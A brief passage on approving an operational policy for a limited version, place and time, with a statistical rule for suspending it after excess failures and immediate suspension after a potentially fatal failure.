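Approval should apply to one version of the policy, in stated places and conditions, for a limited time, and should include a rule for withdrawing the policy. If the approved failure rate is 1 percent, about three failures are expected in 300 missions. Seven or more would occur only about 3 percent of the time at that rate, and are a good reason to suspend use. If a failure could kill someone, use should be suspended after the first one, and a near miss should be enough to start an investigation.
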